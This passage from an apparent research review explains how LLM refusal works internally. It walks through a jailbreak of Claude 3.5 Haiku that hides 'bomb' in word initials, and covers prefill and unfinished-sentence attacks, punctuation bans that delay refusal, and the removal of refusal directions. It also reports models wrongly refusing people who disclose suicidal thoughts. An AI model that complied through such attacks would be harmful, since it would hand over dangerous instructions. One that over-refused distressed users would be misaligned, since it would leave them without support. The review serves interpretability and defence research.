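The other requests gave similar results. With the infectious-disease feature, the model declined to explain the experiment because it might involve a "potentially dangerous pathogen". With the sexual-content feature, it refused the hugging request on the grounds that it shouldn't generate sexually explicit content.

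Steering with $r$ made the model refuse the request it had received, for no coherent reason, whereas steering with the scam feature made it refuse a request that nobody had made. It seems that the harm features changed how the model represented the request, and that this change led to the refusal.

### Whether the stated reason is evidence

A reader of the write-up objected that a model may commit to refusing first and make up the reason afterwards, citing an earlier experiment in which a model steered into refusing to explain how to make a teddy bear gave absurd justifications. Arditi agreed that a model's stated reasons often have little to do with the real cause of a refusal, but said that here they corresponded to the steered features.

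That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The steering changed the activations on the prompt, and attention can read them again while the model writes its reasons. The response would then mention scams even if the refusal had started in some other way. So the wording shows that the feature's meaning reached the response, but it is weak evidence about what caused the refusal.

The effect of steering on $R$ is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anything the model wrote. On the hugging request, steering with the top three features had a large effect on $R$, and steering with randomly chosen features had a smaller one.

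However, Arditi describes the three prompts as "very cherry-picked" and doesn't expect the method to give very interpretable features for requests far from the border. Even near the border, the method seems sensitive to phrasing. The researchers also related harm features to $r$ without measuring anything in between, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect passes through harmful-request features.

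### Lowering harm features on harmful requests

Yeo and colleagues ran the opposite test. They took requests that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse, lowered the harm features, and measured how the refusal features changed.

To do this, they had to separate harm features from refusal features. They took seven categories of harmful request, each of which the models refused more than 80% of the time, and used their combined ranking rule to choose a set of influential features for each. They labeled a feature a refusal feature if it appeared in all seven sets, and a harm feature otherwise. This gave 7 refusal features for Gemma and 10 for Llama. The reasoning is that a feature for drugs should matter only when the request is about drugs, while a feature for declining should matter in every category. The labels "harm" and "refusal" therefore describe how widely a feature recurs across categories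 rather than what it means.

A preliminary experiment gave the labels some support. The researchers clamped one group of features while holding the other at its original values. Clamping the recurring features made the models comply far more often than clamping harm features from other categories, and more often than clamping the harm features chosen for the category being tested. On Llama, clamping the harm features had hardly any effect, as we'd expect if they act through the refusal features, since holding those fixed blocks that route. On Gemma, the harm features had more effect, so some of their influence probably bypasses the recurring set.

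For the main experiment, the researchers let the refusal features respond. They clamped the harm features to negative values and computed the suppression rate:

$$\text{suppression} = \frac{A(F_R) - A(F_R \mid \text{harm features clamped})}{A(F_R)}$$

Here $A(F_R)$ is the activity of the refusal features on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where it peaks. If the activity falls from 10 to 5.2, the rate is 0.48. As a control, they clamped a random set with 100 times as many features. The results are averages over the seven categories.

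| Features clamped | Suppression of refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, harm features | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma, random features | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama, harm features | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama, random features | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Lowering the harm features removed about half of the refusal features' activity in both models, and the first token shifted away from "I". Of the experiments on open models, this one gives the most direct evidence that harm features lead to refusal features, because it changes the harm features and measures the effect on the refusal features.

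However, this method can't distinguish harm features from refusal features. A general harmful-request feature would respond to requests about drugs, fraud and violence, so it would appear in all seven sets and count as a refusal feature. Yeo and colleagues therefore tested the connection from features for particular harms to all the features that the categories share.

The feature selection may also have inflated the effect. Both groups came from a shortlist of features whose directions are close to $r$. Clamping such a feature to a negative value subtracts some of $r$ from the residual stream, which makes any later feature that reads along $r$ less active. Some of the suppression could therefore come from overlap between directions, without any learned step from "drugs" to "decline". The control doesn't rule this out, because most random features don't point along $r$. A stricter control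 would use random features that are equally close to $r$.

### Connections that hold across prompts

Anthropic's researchers looked for the two stages in Claude 3.5 Haiku without using $r$. The edges of an attribution graph hold for only one prompt. Because a transcoder's weights don't change between prompts, the product of one feature's decoder vector and another's encoder vector, $v_{s \to t}$, gives a fixed strength for the connection between them.

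These raw strengths can mislead. Because of superposition, two unrelated features may overlap enough to have a large weight even though they are never active together. The researchers therefore scaled each weight by how active the source typically is when the target is active:

$$W_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\, a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; v_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activities of the source and the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. Suppose a bombs feature and a poetry feature each have a raw weight of 0.5 to a harmful-request feature. If the bombs feature has an average activity of 2 when the harmful-request feature is active, its scaled weight is 1. If the poetry feature is never active when the harmful-request feature is, its scaled weight is 0. These scaled weights are called global weights. They cover only connections through the residual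 stream, so they leave out what attention carries from one token position to another.

The researchers started from a general harmful-request feature and followed the global weights in both directions. The features feeding into it often represented particular harms or categories of harm, and they weren't specific to conversations with an assistant. The features it fed into included refusal features deeper in the model. This analysis identified harmful-request features as a separate step between the features for particular harms and the refusal features, which the experiments on Gemma and Llama did not. However, it describes only the transcoder's weights, and the researchers don't report how many of the strong connections didn't fit this pattern. The evidence that these connections matter to the original model comes from interventions on single prompts, such as the one about bleach and ammonia.

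They also built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these features were strongly connected in the global weights. So the features that matter for refusing one harmful request tend to matter for refusing others, which a single graph could not have shown.

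### More than one switch

Anthropic's researchers compared the decoder vectors of the several dozen influential features and found several loose clusters with different meanings. If the model refused by using a single linear classifier, with every harm feature adding to one score, the influential features should write to the residual stream in much the same direction. The researchers took the clusters to suggest a more complicated mechanism. The clustering was weak, though, and the analysis doesn't show what each cluster does.

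They suggest one possible picture, a funnel in which many specific harm features would feed into a few general notions of harm or sensitivity, which would then trigger a few standard forms of refusal. They leave open how many of these general notions there are.

Joad and colleagues studied eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and a Llama model of similar size. For each kind, they listed the SAE features that were active more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. A small core of features recurred across the lists, with labels that included harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation. Many other features appeared in only one or a few lists, with labels such as harassment or abilities the model lacks. The shared core helps explain why steering with any of the eleven directions has a similar effect on how often the model refuses. The less widely shared features help explain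 why the wording of the refusals differs.

Removing directions had less uniform results than adding them. The researchers pooled harmful prompts that each model had refused and measured how many it no longer refused after the removal.

| Direction removed | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the eleven | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| One computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds | 81% | 70% | 87% |

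If a single switch controlled refusal, every direction that turned refusal on should also have been able to turn it off. Most of them left the majority of refusals in place when used to suppress refusal, so raising refusal is a poor test of how many mechanisms there are. The SAE features come only from the token just before the response. This is a limitation because features that detect harm and features that determine how the model responds may both be active there, so the core could contain either or both.

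### What fine-tuning adds

The harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for backdoors in hacking, were mostly active on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. The harmful-request features were instead mostly active on conversations with an assistant, and dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had few refusal features. Anthropic's researchers therefore hypothesize that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning combines them into general harmful-request features that trigger refusals.

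Preliminary checks led Arditi to a similar view, that base models learn some feature for harm and safety training makes use of it. This fits the proposal by Galichin and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active.

However, fine-tuning does not seem to create the whole connection between harm features and refusal features, because base models sometimes refuse too. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to three models that had only been pretrained. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%.

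The researchers then searched each base model for a small group of MLP neurons that could produce refusals on its own and whose removal would make the model comply. The groups they found contained less than 1% of the neurons. When run with only these groups, the models refused every harmful request in a new collection. With the groups removed, the models refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Removing random groups of the same size increased harmful responses much less.

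These numbers are less decisive than they appear, because the search explicitly rewarded refusals from the group and compliance from the remaining neurons, while the random groups were not optimized. The search included no reward for answering harmless requests, so a group could reach 100% by refusing everything. Repeated searches of the same model also found groups that overlapped by only 26% on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model contains several redundant refusal circuits, but the search may instead be flexible enough to assemble a refusing group from many different neurons.

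The refusals by unmodified base models don't depend on any of this, and they are enough to change the hypothesis, because they show that some route from harmful requests to refusals exists before safety training, at least in these models. Fine-tuning probably strengthens and extends that route, and may build others. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and repeated the search at successive checkpoints, adjacent groups overlapped by 78–98%. That is compatible with gradual change, but each search started from the previous group, which makes a high overlap more likely.

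### A harmful subject without a harmful request

People who tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts are usually expressing distress, not asking for help with doing harm. On the two-stage account, such a disclosure should activate harm features because the subject is dangerous, but not harmful-request features, so the model shouldn't refuse. A refusal can itself be unsafe, since it may leave a person in distress without any reply to what they said.

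In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight chat models posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Six of the models rarely refused. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21–28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 9–19%. These figures include both explicit refusals and responses that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy.

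The researchers tested whether these refusals use the same mechanism as refusals of harmful requests by computing a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. The direction still predicted which posts the two models would explicitly refuse. When a refused post was compared with one the model engaged with, the refused post scored higher along the direction 73–90% of the time for Phi-4-mini and 88–93% for Llama, depending on the dataset.

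They then tested the effect of removing the direction, using posts chosen so that the model had originally refused about half. They generated new responses with the direction intact and with it removed. A language model checked each response for refusal and for 29 possible problems, such as missing signs of distress or giving wrong information about where to find help. The table shows the results, in percent, for posts from a Reddit forum on suicidal thoughts.

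| Measure | Model | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | Phi-4-mini | 19.7 | 0.5 | 17.2 |
| Explicit refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| Names the suicide risk | Phi-4-mini | 49.8 | 38.4 | 51.9 |
| Names the suicide risk | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 52.6 | 74.5 |
| At least one problem | Phi-4-mini | 44.7 | 71.4 | 47.8 |
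| At least one problem | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 71.9 | 46.4 |

The explicit refusals almost disappeared, as they did on the other two datasets, and the random direction had little effect. This is good causal evidence that a direction for refusing harmful requests also contributes to refusals when people ask for nothing harmful. In Phi-4-mini, though, the other kinds of disengagement on the Reddit posts did not become rarer (15.6% before and 18.1% after), so the direction doesn't account for every way that model avoids a disclosure.

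The responses also had at least one problem more often and named the risk less often. If the direction represented only the decision to decline, removing it shouldn't have made the models less likely to mention suicide, so it may also carry some information about danger. Anthropic's researchers had already suggested that the refusal directions found in earlier studies may represent harm in general more than refusal.

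These results could fit the two-stage account in at least two ways. The models may misclassify a disclosure as a harmful request, which then leads to refusal through the usual two stages. Or features for suicide may promote refusal directly, without passing through harmful-request features. Goel and colleagues note that their findings don't establish that the models interpret disclosures as harmful requests. A single direction can't distinguish the two explanations, but recording the activity of harmful-request features on the posts might.

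Other results suggest that a stronger representation of harm does not always mean more refusal. When the prompt included labels describing signs of suicide risk in the Reddit posts, Llama's disengagement rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. The prompt also told the model to use the labels to guide supportive language, and that instruction may have caused the drop. A response protocol written with clinicians reduced disengagement in the models that refused most and greatly reduced the number of responses with problems.

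In Phi-4-mini, the protocol worked partly by lowering activations along the refusal direction. When Goel and colleagues reproduced this shift without the protocol, disengagement on the Reddit posts fell from 35.3% to 15.2%, while a random shift of the same size lowered it only to 32.8%. Cancelling the shift with the protocol in place raised disengagement from 1.7% to 10.5%. Yet only 3.7% of those responses had a problem, so most of the protocol's benefit came from something other than suppressing refusal. In Llama, cancelling the shift did not bring the refusals back.

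### Graphs of twenty inattentive responses

Goel and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study how small models respond to such disclosures. They selected 20 responses that barely addressed the person's distress, six from Gemma-2-2B and seven each from Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each response, they picked up to ten distinctive words, built a graph for each word and merged the graphs. A language model then sorted the features into concepts shared across each model's responses.

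| Model | Pattern in the merged graphs |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Concepts for distress feed into a hub of hedging and negation, as in "I'm not a professional" |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Concepts for suicide and depression lead to apologies and the format of a forum post |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Concepts for suicide risk activate concepts for crisis resources, but a separate template for supportive letters shapes the response |

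In all three models, features for the risk were present, but generic writing habits dominated the response. This suggests that a model can represent a danger without that representation determining what it writes. The failure would then occur after the first stage.

The graphs are weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The researchers did not intervene on them, and had not tested the refusal direction in any of the three models. They had no transcoders for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so they traced its responses through a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B's most likely next token matched the word to be explained in only 38 of 70 graphs. The researchers also excluded common words and words shorter than three letters, so no graph explains an opening "I", which limits their use for studying refusal. Goel and colleagues say that a direct test would compare graphs for matched refused and engaged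 responses, then intervene on the concepts that differ.

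## A jailbreak in which the model recognized the harm too late

If a model refuses because harm features activate harmful-request features, a jailbreak could work by preventing that activation. Lindsey and colleagues traced a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the activation failed to happen at the start of the response but happened a few words later. The user gave the model the phrase "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and asked it to combine the first letters of the words and explain how to make what they spell, answering immediately without thinking step by step.

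The model writes "BOMB." and then a sentence that names materials for an explosive. It begins the next sentence with "However" and refuses to give detailed instructions, describing this as unethical and potentially illegal. The response contains both compliance and refusal, so the researchers could build attribution graphs at several points and see what changed between them.

### The graph of the open request

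As a baseline prompt, they used the open request from earlier, "How do I make a bomb?", which the model refuses. The graph for the opening "I" shows a route like the two-stage one, with an extra step that combines the object with the action:

1. The features for bombs and other weapons combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features.
2. The "making a bomb" features activate features for requests about dangerous weapons.
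3. Together with features for a human-assistant conversation, those activate a group of harmful-request and refusal features, which promote "I".

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that harmful-request features in this model are often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's reply. When the request is stated openly, the model has everything it needs to refuse before those line breaks, so it can start refusing with the first word of its reply.

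### Spelling a word without representing it

In the jailbreak, the first thing the model writes is "BOMB". The attribution graph for this token suggests that the model had not worked out the word before writing it. Features for "Babies" and for taking first letters activate features that promote words starting with B, and other groups of features work in parallel on the letters that follow. Their effects add up only at the output, and the graph shows no earlier step where the letters combine into a representation of a bomb.

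Suppose a model has three groups of features, one for each of the first three letters of a word, and each group adds 3 to the score of every word with the right letter in that position. "BOMB" scores 9, "TOMB" and "BOAT" score 6 each, and "CAKE" scores 0. If these are the only candidates, converting the scores to probabilities gives "BOMB" about 91%, although nothing in the calculation represents an explosive.

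The model's mistakes fit this account. It almost always gets the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it produces something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH". A model that already represented the concept of a bomb would probably be less likely to write these non-words. The graph doesn't fully explain the spelling, though, because the features for a later B, which ought to help, make no positive contribution to "BOMB".

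Because information passes only forwards, the model can't revise its processing of the earlier line breaks once it has written "BOMB". Lindsey and colleagues found two features in that part of the prompt, one on a line break and one on the "Assistant" tag, that seemed related to harmful requests or refusals. Both were active at only about 2% of their level on the baseline prompt. The model can therefore only recognize the request at later positions, while it is already writing the reply.

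### After the word appears

Once the model has written "BOMB", features for bombs and explosives become active, but the model still continues with "To" 87% of the time. According to the graph, "To" comes mainly from features that represent a request for instructions and the start of a recipe. The explosives features don't feed into refusal features.

The graphs for the next words, "make a bomb", show mostly copying from earlier text and the grammatical pattern "To (verb) a (noun)", with no strong path towards refusal. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "make" with "detect" in the prompt, the model began "BOMB. To detect a bomb," and gave ordinary safety advice. The opening therefore seems to follow a template that uses whatever verb the user supplies.

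Lindsey and colleagues then looked on the "BOMB" token for features that might relate to harmful requests or refusals. They found two plausible candidates, active at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the baseline prompt. They suggest that the model at this point represents both a bomb and a request for instructions, but not a request for instructions to make a bomb. In the open request, "make" and "bomb" are in the same short question. In the jailbreak, "make one" is in the user's turn and "BOMB" is in the reply, so attention heads would have to combine the two, which the researchers suspect they fail to do.

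To test this, they activated different features on the "BOMB" token and looked at what the model would write next.

| Feature activated on "BOMB" | Harmful-request activity (% of baseline) | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Negligible |
| "Make a bomb" | 70 | 85% |
| "Bomb" in general | 22 | 6% |

With the specific feature, the model refused immediately. Lindsey and colleagues also tried the general bomb features at a range of strengths, but the probability of refusal never exceeded 6%, and refusal was never the most likely outcome. The general features did have some effect. In one sample, the model began "To make a bomb," then stopped and refused, earlier than it does without intervention.

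This is a good comparison because both kinds of feature concern bombs. If strengthening any signal about bombs were enough to cause a refusal, the general features should have worked too. The researchers raised the specific feature to ten times the level it reaches later in the same response, so the experiment shows that the feature can trigger a refusal, but not that it would do so at a normal level on "BOMB". The refusal also appeared only when the attention patterns were free to change, so the graph is missing part of the path from the feature to the refusal.

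### Recognition in the middle of a sentence

The model itself first combines the action and the object when it writes "To make a bomb,". Two "making a bomb" features then reach roughly 80% of their activity on the baseline prompt. In the attribution graph at the comma, they activate harmful-request and refusal features, as they do on the baseline prompt. But the model usually goes on to give the instructions.

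The table follows the chance of turning back through the response.

| Text so far | Chance of turning to a refusal |
|---|---|
| "BOMB." | Negligible |
| "To make a bomb," | About 5% (the next word is "I") |
| The verb that starts the instructions | About 30% of completions |
| The first material | Very low until the clause or sentence ends |
| The full stop | High: "However" 59%, "I" 12%, "But" 12% |

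The rise from 5% to 30% doesn't show that the model became six times as likely to refuse by writing one more word, because the two figures measure different things. The 5% is the probability of a single word at the comma, while the 30% counts every completion that avoids complying somewhere after the verb. If all the other completions from the comma went through that same verb, the total chance that the model would avoid complying from the comma onwards would be about 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30, or roughly a third.

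Much depends on whether a refusal can fit into the sentence. After the verb, the model can still finish the sentence grammatically without giving the information, by naming a vague object such as "certain chemicals" and adding a clause saying that it will not provide specific instructions. Once the model has named a particular material, it largely loses this option. The researchers checked the plausible next words at each position by hand and found that, in most positions, the model had over a 99% probability of continuing the list.

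Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to English grammar and to the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, says that many features push the model to finish a sentence it has started, even when it detects that it should refuse. This could plausibly result from training on text in which people usually finish their sentences. However, the probabilities don't isolate the effect of grammar, because materials that often appear together in text predict one another. Some of the 99% could therefore come from the model's knowledge of the subject.

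### Why the refusal begins at a new sentence

At the full stop, the model is no longer under pressure to finish the sentence. In the graph for "However", the "making a bomb" features activate harmful-request features. These combine with "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops and elsewhere, to promote contrasting words such as "but" and "however". The model seems to have been ready to refuse for several words before the start of a new sentence gave it an opportunity.

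The model can begin its refusal here with "I", as in "I cannot", or with "However". "I cannot" is a natural immediate reply to the user, but "However" fits better after a sentence that has just complied with the request. One group of refusal features promotes the usual "I" and suppresses "However". Without any intervention, "However" is more likely than "I", at 59% to 12%.

To test the role of the new-sentence features, Lindsey and colleagues clamped them to zero at the full stop, once with the attention patterns frozen at their original values and once with the patterns free to change.

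| Condition | Most likely next word | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | "However" (59%) | Refuses after a contrasting word |
| New-sentence features at zero, attention frozen | "I" (81%) | Refuses directly |
| New-sentence features at zero, attention free | "then" (98%) | Continues the instructions |

The results are opposite because the clamped features can act in two ways. They can contribute directly to later features and to the output. With attention frozen, clamping removes only this contribution, so "However" loses its support and the competing group of refusal features produces "I". The clamped features can also change which earlier tokens the attention heads read from. When attention is not frozen, clamping removes this effect too, and the refusal disappears.

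The graph, which holds attention fixed, correctly predicts the first result but not the second. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the key mechanism runs through attention. At the start of a sentence, some heads may attend to the earlier words that reveal the request, but attend elsewhere without the new-sentence features. Nobody has traced those heads in this case. The lower-case "then" also suggests that the model continued the earlier sentence as if the full stop had not ended it. If so, the intervention also restored the grammatical pressure.

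An experiment that changed only the prompt also supports this explanation. If the model gets its chance to refuse at sentence boundaries, removing them should delay the refusal. When the researchers told the model not to use punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective, and in their example the model kept complying past the point where it had previously stopped. However, they give only one example, and the unusual style instruction could have affected the response in other ways.

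### Not recognized, or recognized too weakly

The model may have complied because it didn't recognize the request as harmful until it had restated it. Alternatively, it may have recognized the harm, perhaps earlier, but too weakly to override everything pushing it to continue.

The first explanation fits the opening of the response well. The graph contains no representation of a bomb before "BOMB", and afterwards the specific "making a bomb" features are missing until the model writes those words. Activating one of them early was enough to make the model refuse.

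From the comma onwards, only the second explanation fits. By then the relevant features had reached about 80% of their baseline activity, but the model still had only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal with the next word. If recognition were all that mattered, that much activity should have brought the chance of refusal closer to its usual level. Anthropic's statement that the model recognized the danger well before it could turn back can only refer to the stretch between the restatement and the full stop, which is less than one sentence.

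Grammar alone doesn't seem to determine the outcome there either. Lindsey and colleagues mention that if "Metabolism" replaces "Mustard" in the prompt, the model refuses with high probability at the same point in the response. The initials and the half-finished sentence are unchanged, so the grammatical pressure should be much the same. The substitution must change the strength of the refusal signal or of the competing tendency to comply, but the researchers don't report which. The jailbreak's success therefore depends on its exact wording, and it would be risky to generalize from the percentages.

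At the "BOMB" token, activity of 30% and 10% in two features could be weak recognition of the request or just a reaction to an alarming word. The intervention doesn't show which, since it added a large amount of a different feature. A more informative test would be to raise the two weak features to their baseline levels and see whether the model then refused. The researchers may also have overlooked relevant features, because they picked the candidates by inspection. "Making a bomb" features can't be the only route to refusal, since Anthropic later traced a variant of the jailbreak that the model refused, and its graph contained no features that seemed specific to making a bomb.

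The graphs leave out the two most important causes here. They contain only active features, so they can't show why the harmful-request features barely activated on "BOMB". They also can't show why the attention heads failed to connect "make one" with "BOMB", or how a new sentence later helped the model refuse.

### Delayed refusals in open models

Researchers have since found parts of this pattern in open models, using other jailbreaks and mostly other methods. The closest match to the new-sentence effect is in Kim, Park and Choi's *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models 210 harmful questions, either complete or rewritten as unfinished sentences that the model had to continue. Every model produced harmful text more often when given the unfinished versions. When the models refused, they mostly did so after the sentence had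 ended.

Telling the models not to end the sentence delayed the refusal substantially, much as the ban on punctuation did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The wording at the break also mattered. The models were safer when the unfinished sentence stopped after "Actually," than when they were given the complete question. A refusal reads naturally after "Actually,", so this fits Kim, Park and Choi's hypothesis that the attack works best where a refusal would sound out of place. It also resembles the 30% of completions in which Claude declined grammatically in the middle of a sentence.

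They then looked for neurons whose activity correlated with sentence-ending punctuation and tested them in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Doubling these neurons' activity produced more immediate refusals, but quadrupling it produced fewer refusals and more text unrelated to the request. Amplifying another group, associated with continuing a sentence, led to more harmful responses.

These interventions are evidence that ending a sentence helps cause a refusal. They provide little evidence about whether the models recognized the harm, because the experiments did not measure whether the models represented it while complying. A language model assigned the harm scores, and any score above zero counted as a successful attack, so mild lapses counted the same as serious ones.

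Kim, Park and Choi tried to fix the problem by training models to refuse in mid-sentence. On Llama, this helped with one distinctive kind of unfinished sentence but made almost no difference to other kinds in the training data. On Qwen3-4B, refusals came sooner but harmful responses became more frequent. They think this kind of training conflicts with the model's learned tendency to produce coherent text.

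### The pull of an opening already written

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied a simpler attack called a prefill, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's response, usually to express agreement. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a prefill reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

In this case, the model recognized the harm by the end of the prompt. Kwon trained a linear probe to detect harmful requests from the activations at the prompt's last token. On a scale from 0 to 1, requests that the model complied with under attack scored 0.975 on average, and harmless requests scored 0.055. The attack can't lower the score, since the prefill comes after the token used by the probe. Kwon found that the model forms a strong representation of harm and then complies anyway, as Claude did after "To make a bomb,".

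The strength of that representation still matters when the prefill is less forceful. Kwon tested such a prefill, and the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. In a random pair with one request from each group, the refused request has the higher harm score 63–72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. This supports the idea that two tendencies compete, although the sample was only 70 requests and the topics were not matched.

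Kwon also tested where in the response a signal of harm can restore refusal, by adding a harm direction to the activations under attack:

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| First half of the response | 42% |
| Whole response | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |

A random direction of the same size restored 14% on average, so part of the first-half effect is probably disruption. Still, the difference between the halves suggests that a model can recognize harm too late for the recognition to change what it writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku did begin to refuse, but only after ending a sentence. Kwon's window covered the prefilled words and the next 18 tokens, so it may often have ended before the model finished its first sentence.

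Kwon tested a base model with no safety training. Blocking the early part of the response from attending to the prefill reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left the rate at 64%. The prefill therefore seems to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, which exists before refusal training. Lindsey and colleagues proposed much the same for Claude, but had no base-model comparison.

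*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) locates the same tension in attention heads. In open models including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating individual heads changed how often a related jailbreak succeeded, and the heads were grouped by their effects into "safety" and "continuation" heads. The graphs of Claude do not explain the role of attention heads, but the jailbreak there is different and the heads may not do the same job.

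### Signs of recognition while a model complies

Other work looks for recognition of harm during the response itself. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after harmful text. To detect this tendency earlier, they interrupt a response after $t$ tokens, add the words "Note that this is", and measure how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical":

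$$L_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P\left(d_j \mid x,\ y_{1:t},\ s,\ d_{1:j-1}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{1:t}$ is the response so far, $s$ is the added phrase, and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low value means the model assigns those words a high probability. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the lowest value reached during the response separated harmful from harmless responses much better than a single check at the end. Under one jailbreak, the signal was strongest just after the harmful content appeared and then faded.

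That timing is the nearest thing in these studies to Claude's late recognition. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model remains aware of harm while it writes, but that the pressure to produce fluent text overrides this awareness. However, their test may partly create the awareness it measures. The added phrase starts a new sentence and is close to a request for a judgement, so it gives the model the kind of opportunity that Claude lacked until it reached the full stop. A model could pass the test even if it would not have represented the harm while writing without the added phrase.

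A defence built on this signal stopped an average of 95% of jailbreak attempts on Qwen, compared with 31% for the undefended model. The defence uses a copy of the model with extra training to strengthen the signal, so its success rate does not measure what the original model recognizes.

Attribution graphs of open models give more direct evidence, but only for a few prompts. Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* describes a jailbreak that led the chat version of Gemma-2-2B to write a phishing email. Features for computer security and illegal activity were active even as the model complied. The conversation stated the harmful aim openly and included an earlier refusal, so their activation is unsurprising. The post also reports no intervention on these features.

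Zenity Labs' *Appendix* describes a response in which Qwen3-1.7B partly complied, surrounding practical steps for a cyberattack with disclaimers. Suppressing a feature that promotes "I" made the model comply more fully, and amplifying an earlier, uninterpretable feature made it refuse outright. This suggests that compliance and refusal competed in this case too. But much of the earlier feature's input came from error nodes, so we can't tell from the graph whether the feature was active because the model recognized the request as harmful.

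*JailbreakScope* conflicts with Kwon's results. It tracks five models throughout their responses under seven kinds of jailbreak, and finds that the jailbreaks shift the models' internal representations towards those of safe requests. This suggests that jailbreaks often work by weakening the model's recognition of harm. The same attacks also strengthen components that favour an affirmative response and suppress those that produce refusals. The conflict may come from the choice of attack. Kwon points out that a prefill leaves the prompt unchanged, whereas jailbreaks that rewrite the prompt can change or weaken the model's representation of harm before it writes anything.

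## Comparing jailbreaks with baseline prompts

An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, so it can't show which features would normally have made the model refuse but stayed inactive on a jailbreak prompt. To find them, researchers run a second prompt, called the baseline prompt, and compare the two. A finding such as "the jailbreak suppressed the refusal features" is therefore a comparison between two prompts, and a different baseline can reverse it.

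### How the baseline affects the answer

Suppose a jailbreak hides a request for bomb-making instructions in a story about a baker. We could compare it with the same request made openly or with a harmless request for a cake recipe. These are invented activities for four features:

| Feature | Open request | Jailbreak | Cake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Bombs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
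| Fiction | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Baking | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Compared with the open request, the jailbreak lowers the refusal feature by 75%, so it seems to work by suppressing refusal. Compared with the cake request, the jailbreak raises the refusal feature from 0 to 2 and lowers only the baking feature. Both comparisons are correct. The first helps to explain why the model didn't refuse, while the second shows how the model processes an attack differently from an ordinary question.

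This dependence also arises outside jailbreaks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model behind a behaviour, notes that the counterfactual input (the prompt that supplies the replacement activations) largely defines the task. For multiple-choice questions, its counterfactual inputs change the answers' order or symbols. A method tested this way will mostly find the parts of the model that pick the right letter, even if the question is about science.

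A harmless baseline is more informative the less it differs from the refused request. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of prompts this way. For each request that a model should refuse, they made a minimal edit that removes the reason for refusing but keeps the topic, key terms and sentence structure. In a request for someone's phone number, for example, they might replace only the person. They kept a set only if all six models in the study refused the original requests and answered the edited ones. This makes the contrast clear but excludes borderline requests, and jailbreaks are often borderline.

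Many jailbreaks are templates that contain the harmful request word for word, so another design compares the same request with and without the template. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared SAE features on the request's tokens in the two prompts. They discarded any feature that changed in more than 95% of the prompt pairs, since a change that common more likely reflects the style of the templates than the jailbreak. This design can't provide a baseline for a jailbreak that rewords the request, because both prompts must contain the request's exact words.

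### A refused jailbreak that made a poor baseline

A sensible baseline misled Anthropic's researchers when they studied the jailbreak that hides "bomb" in the initials of other words. They wanted a baseline closer to the jailbreak than an open request is, so they chose a prompt that spells the word out as "B O M B", asks the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one, and tells it to answer immediately. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses this prompt. The researchers expected it to be an intermediate case, in which the disguise pushed the model towards complying but not far enough.

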